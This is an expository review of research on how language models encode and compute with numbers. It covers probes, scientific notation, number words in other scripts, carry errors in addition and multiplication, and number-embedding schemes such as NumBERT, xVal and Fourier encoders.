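Remainders provide another test of whether the last hidden state contains earlier digits. For a six-digit number in Llama 3, the remainder after division by 10,000 requires a digit from the token before the last. *Convergent Evolution* reports that linear probes could separate these remainders in pre-trained models for numbers up to 999,999. Probes for the remainder after division by 7 stayed at chance. The hidden state could still contain the information, because the digits together determine the remainder, but a linear probe can't calculate it from them.

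### Scientific notation and scientific papers

Probes estimate numbers less accurately in real text than in test questions. On scientific papers, the probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained on Mistral 7B had a median error of 19% and an R² of 0.51. It must have been close for many numbers and very far off for others. Normally distributed errors could produce both figures only if the numbers in the papers typically lay within a factor of about 1.5 of their average, but papers contain years, percentages and sample sizes, which vary far more than that.

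A probe would produce this pattern if it mainly learned the most common kinds of number. The pattern would also appear if different kinds of number were represented along separate directions, as Yuchi and colleagues propose. They suggest trying several linear probes at once, or a small neural network, which might show whether the information the first probe missed is present.

A single linear probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation reached an R² above 0.998, so one direction works for both, at least in these questions. Probes trained on only one notation transferred poorly to the other, but this doesn't show that the model encodes the two differently. Those probes apparently found some other direction that happened to fit the notation they were trained on. Štefánik and colleagues' probes had a similar problem when they were trained only on arithmetic prompts.

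The model seems to take more layers to process numbers in scientific notation. Probes for these numbers worked best near the top of the network, perhaps because the model first has to combine two parts, such as the 5.7 and the exponent in 5.7 × 10^2. Yuchi and colleagues suspect that the result comes too late to help the model compare one number with another.

There is little evidence about numbers below 1. All the exponents in Yuchi and colleagues' questions were positive, and Levy and Geva probed only whole numbers. Good results on 5.7 × 10^2 therefore don't show that the same probes would work on 5.7 × 10^−3.

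### Number words and unfamiliar digits

Wallace and colleagues found that word vectors encode the sizes of number words fairly well. Levy and Geva tested whether language models use the same code for words as for digits. They applied digit probes trained on numerals like "22" to Llama 3 8B's hidden states for the words "zero" to "fifty". At the best layer, 14, the probes gave the correct number for 35 of the 51 words (68.6%). Choosing the best of 32 layers inflates this figure somewhat, but guessing would succeed only about 2% of the time. The probes' training data included no number words, so the words must share much of the digit code.

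*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports further signs of a shared code for digits and words in Llama 3. The model's hidden states for an expression in digits were similar to those for the same expression in words, such as "five plus three". When the model was about to write a number in digits, its layers up to about the 25th gave the English word and the numeral similar probabilities. In later layers, the numeral was much more probable. But similar hidden states don't show how precisely the model encodes a number's value, so Levy and Geva's test is more informative about precision.

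Štefánik and colleagues trained a sine probe on the embeddings of nine of the words from "one" to "ten", without any numerals, and tested it on the one left out. In five models, it identified between five and eight of the ten words, compared with three or four for an older sine probe. This is well above chance despite the probe having only nine training examples, but below the 11 out of 12 that the same kind of probe achieved for months. Months form a circle, so each has neighbours on both sides, while "one" and "ten" are at the ends of the list and require extrapolation. "One" is also a pronoun, which probably affects its embedding.

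Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, wrote 336 arithmetic problems in the familiar digits and in 20 other scripts, from Devanagari to Balinese, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Average accuracy fell by about 66% to 87% when the same problems were written in the other scripts.

The models could still read most of these digits. When Reddy and colleagues asked them to convert numbers into the familiar digits, average accuracy ranged from 77% for Llama to 92% for Claude. Claude converted Balinese and Javanese digits perfectly, although neither script appeared in a sample of two million training documents. So much of the loss must occur when the models calculate with the numbers rather than when they identify them.

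Changing the prompt recovered part of the loss. Naming the script made no noticeable difference, while listing which digit corresponds to which helped most. In a regression, this list and a prompt in a matching language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8, while using Devanagari digits divided the odds by about 7.

A script's rarity explains only some of the differences in accuracy. Devanagari accounts for 9.1% of the digits in the sampled documents and Kannada for 0.2%, yet accuracy fell about equally with both. Accuracy was lower for scripts that needed more tokens per digit, even after the regression controlled for the script itself.

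Number words in other languages add a further difficulty because they may combine in unfamiliar ways. French "quatre-vingt-dix", for example, means four twenties and ten. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which models couldn't reliably work out such rules from puzzles.

### Rare numbers

A model sees rare numbers in fewer contexts, so it might represent them less well. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J tended to be more accurate at arithmetic when the terms occurred more often in its training data. The model may therefore have been recalling answers instead of calculating them. Levy and Geva reply that Llama 3 8B gets about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and that there are about 10^14 such sums, far too many for the training text to contain.

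This rules out recall of whole sums in Llama 3, but a model that calculates could still have worse vectors for rare numbers. Common numbers also tend to be smaller and rounder, and so easier to add, so even a strong correlation between accuracy and frequency doesn't show that frequency is the cause. Two of the four numbers that Kadlčík and colleagues' sine probe misread in Llama 3 1B were 0 and 4, which are among the most common, so rarity doesn't clearly explain its errors either.

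### Carries in long additions

A model that writes a sum from left to right has to know whether a carry is coming before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has one token per digit. They gave it 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. For each position in the answer, they defined a carry potential,

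Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with normally distributed noise and then rounds down. If so, its digit should be off by one mainly when Φ is close to a whole number. The errors followed this pattern, and the best fit (R² = 0.80) put the noise's standard deviation at about 0.05. With that much noise, the model would get the carry wrong about 34% of the time when Φ is 0.02 from a whole number, 2% of the time when it is 0.1 away, and practically never when it is halfway between two whole numbers. On this account, the model adds the digits in each column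 correctly, and the wrong digit comes from an imprecise estimate of size.

A simpler rule could also produce this pattern. Baeumel and colleagues found in 2025 that models predict a carry from the next column alone. When three numbers are added, that column determines the carry unless its digits add up to a number ending in 8 or 9, and Φ is usually close to a whole number in those cases too. Comparing additions with the same Φ could tell the explanations apart. For example, Φ is 1.01 whether the next two columns add up to 10 and 1 or to 9 and 11. Noise in Φ would make both additions equally hard, but a model that uses only the next column should fail only on the second.

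Wen and colleagues also used probes to find out where the error arises. In the last layer, at a middle position of the answer, the probes predicted the correct digit with 94.9% accuracy and the carry with 96.8%. These averages include cases that the model got right. When they replaced the model's digits with a probe's predictions of the correct ones, they fixed only about 32% of its errors, so for most errors the correct digit was not easy to recover.

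Wen and colleagues then calculated each digit from two probes, one for the column's own sum and one for Φ, and got the right digit 86.7% of the time. Using the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. They conclude that the noisy carry is the main bottleneck. But part of the noise comes from their probe. They estimated Φ by regression and rounded it down to get the carry, which was right 92.1% of the time. A classifier that read the carry directly from the same layer was right 96.8% of the time. The pattern in the model's own errors is stronger evidence that the carry is the bottleneck, because it doesn't depend on a probe.

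### Errors in multiplication

If noisy carries explained arithmetic errors in general, they should also explain errors in multiplication, which consists of many additions. Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested this in *Close enough?* (October 2026) with 16,991 problems, from one-digit numbers up to three-digit times four-digit numbers. For two-digit numbers, Wen and colleagues' formula fitted the errors of Qwen3.5-2B worse than a constant error rate would (R² = −1.74). One reason may be that carries are much larger in multiplication. Φ stays below 3 when a model adds three numbers but reaches 17 in 99 × 99.

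Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were usually close in size to the right ones, with an average error of 1.1%. When the tens digit was wrong, it was usually still odd if the correct digit was odd and even if it was even. For 47 × 68 = 3196, an answer of 3176 would fit this pattern, since 9 and 7 are both odd.

| Model | Wrong tens digits that are odd or even as they should be | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
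| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Chance is about 44% to 45%, because four of the nine wrong digits match the right one in this way. The pattern is therefore strong in one model, weaker in two of its relatives and absent in Llama and Gemma. The pattern doesn't depend on accuracy alone, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model gave more correct answers but showed it less clearly.

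Bolton and colleagues suggest that the models track a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, which fits the waves of period 2 in number vectors. But a wave of period 2 in the whole product can't explain this for the tens digit, because whether 3196 is odd or even depends only on its last digit. The model would need a feature for the tens digit, or a wave with a period of 4 or 20. A number's last digit and the parity of its tens digit together determine its remainder after division by 20.

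In the two highest columns, which only the longest products reach, most errors were off by one instead (64% and 85%). Noisy carries would produce this pattern, so Wen and colleagues' account may still apply to part of the calculation. Bolton and colleagues looked only at the answers, and no one has yet checked this inside the model.

### Building size into the input

The simplest remedy is to write the numbers with commas. Llama 3 groups digits from the left, so it splits 4359 into 435 and 9, but 922436 into 922 and 436. To add them, it has to match the 9 with the last digit of 436. With commas, 4,359 becomes 4 and 359, and tokens with the same place value line up. Some of the models that Reddy and colleagues tested were at least as accurate with commas as without them, in line with Singh and Strouse's earlier finding that correctly placed commas help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which splits numbers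 into single digits and so has no groups to align, did consistently worse on numbers with separators.

Other separators can reduce accuracy, which was lowest for numbers like 922.436,38, where points separate the thousands and a comma marks the decimal. Reddy and colleagues point out that groups of digits separated by points often occur in training text as IP addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. The format is also ambiguous, because 4.359 could mean either a little over four or more than four thousand.

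Other remedies require new training. *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) introduced NumBERT, a version of BERT trained on text in which every number was rewritten in scientific notation. For example, 314.1 became 3141 followed by a marker and the exponent 2. The exponent gives the order of magnitude directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the count and position of the digits.

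Zhang and colleagues tested what NumBERT captures about the sizes of objects rather than numbers themselves. Given the model's vector for a sentence about a dog, for instance, a linear probe had to predict how dogs' weights are distributed over 12 ranges, each covering one order of magnitude. NumBERT chose the most common range slightly less often than BERT in most tests, but its predictions were closer overall by a measure that penalises distant ranges more than neighbouring ones. It also did better when they applied the probes to new tasks, such as judging which of two objects is larger (76% against 71%). The notation therefore seems to help with rough size more than with precision, though the differences are small.

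With scientific notation, the model still has to learn what each exponent means. xVal (Golkar et al., 2023) instead encodes the value directly, by multiplying the embedding of a single number token by the number. The resulting vectors lie on a straight line, at positions exactly proportional to the numbers, but they carry no separate information about the digits. Reading the last digit of 4,359 from such a vector would require a precision of about one part in ten thousand.

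Fourier embeddings such as FoNE use waves with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so that each digit is easy to read. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, tested whether a similar encoder helps models to add longer numbers than they have trained on. For each number x, their encoder combines

cos(2π|x|/T) and sin(2π|x|/T), with periods T from 10^−3 to 10^12,

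with the output of a small network that receives log₁₀(|x| + 1), and a vector for the sign. In small models, this vector replaced the number's tokens, and a new decoder with access to the aligned digits wrote the answer. In larger models, they added the vector to the ordinary embeddings and trained the hidden states to encode digits and carries. For one model, they also tried Abacus, an earlier method that marks each digit's position within its number.

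| Model (longest numbers in training) | Method | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (6 digits) | ordinary text | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 small (6 digits) | encoder and new decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (15 digits) | ordinary text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (15 digits) | added number vectors | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
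| Qwen3 0.6B (20 digits) | ordinary text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (20 digits) | added number vectors | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (20 digits) | Abacus | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

With the encoder, addition works on numbers a digit or two longer, but accuracy collapses beyond that. This gain may not come from the encoder alone, because the decoder and the extra training targets changed at the same time.

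Even a perfect code for long numbers doesn't help a model that hasn't learned to use it. Across all the six-digit numbers in GPT-2's training, the wave with period 10^8 turns by only 3.6 degrees. Eight-digit numbers take it around the whole circle, so the network receives values that never occurred in training. The encoder's longest wave also has a period of only 10^12, so for numbers of 15 or 20 digits, it encodes the leading digits only roughly, through the logarithm. Llama and Qwen still received these digits as text.

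Barman and colleagues also probed Llama 3.2 1B for the last digit of the sum just before it answered. The probe's accuracy was 12.7% with ordinary training and 84.8% with the added vectors, yet both versions of the model failed on much longer numbers. Since the ordinarily trained model got 94% of sums of trained lengths right, it must have computed the digit somewhere, probably at a layer or position that the probe didn't cover.

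Barman and colleagues draw on Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein to give a deeper reason for these failures. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might have been following the rule of addition, or Kripke's invented rule "quus", which gives the same results below 57 and 5 otherwise. No finite set of examples can decide between the two rules, so Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite test can't show that a model has learned addition. But this argument applies to every learner, including people, so it can't explain why these models fail where they do. The results with Abacus suggest a more specific cause, which is that models have trouble working out which digits belong together. Abacus only marks those digits and contains no rule for carrying, yet it more than tripled accuracy on the longest numbers compared with the added vectors.

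In another test, Barman and colleagues put the rule for column addition in the prompt and asked models to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35 digits. A constant error rate of about 2% per digit would lower accuracy to 48% at 35 digits, so most of the decline could come from longer sums having more digits to get wrong. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 70B, which got 82% of the five-digit sums right, predicts 25% at 35 digits, but the model got none of those sums right. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a fully correct record of the steps, so correct sums weren't always a result of following the rule.
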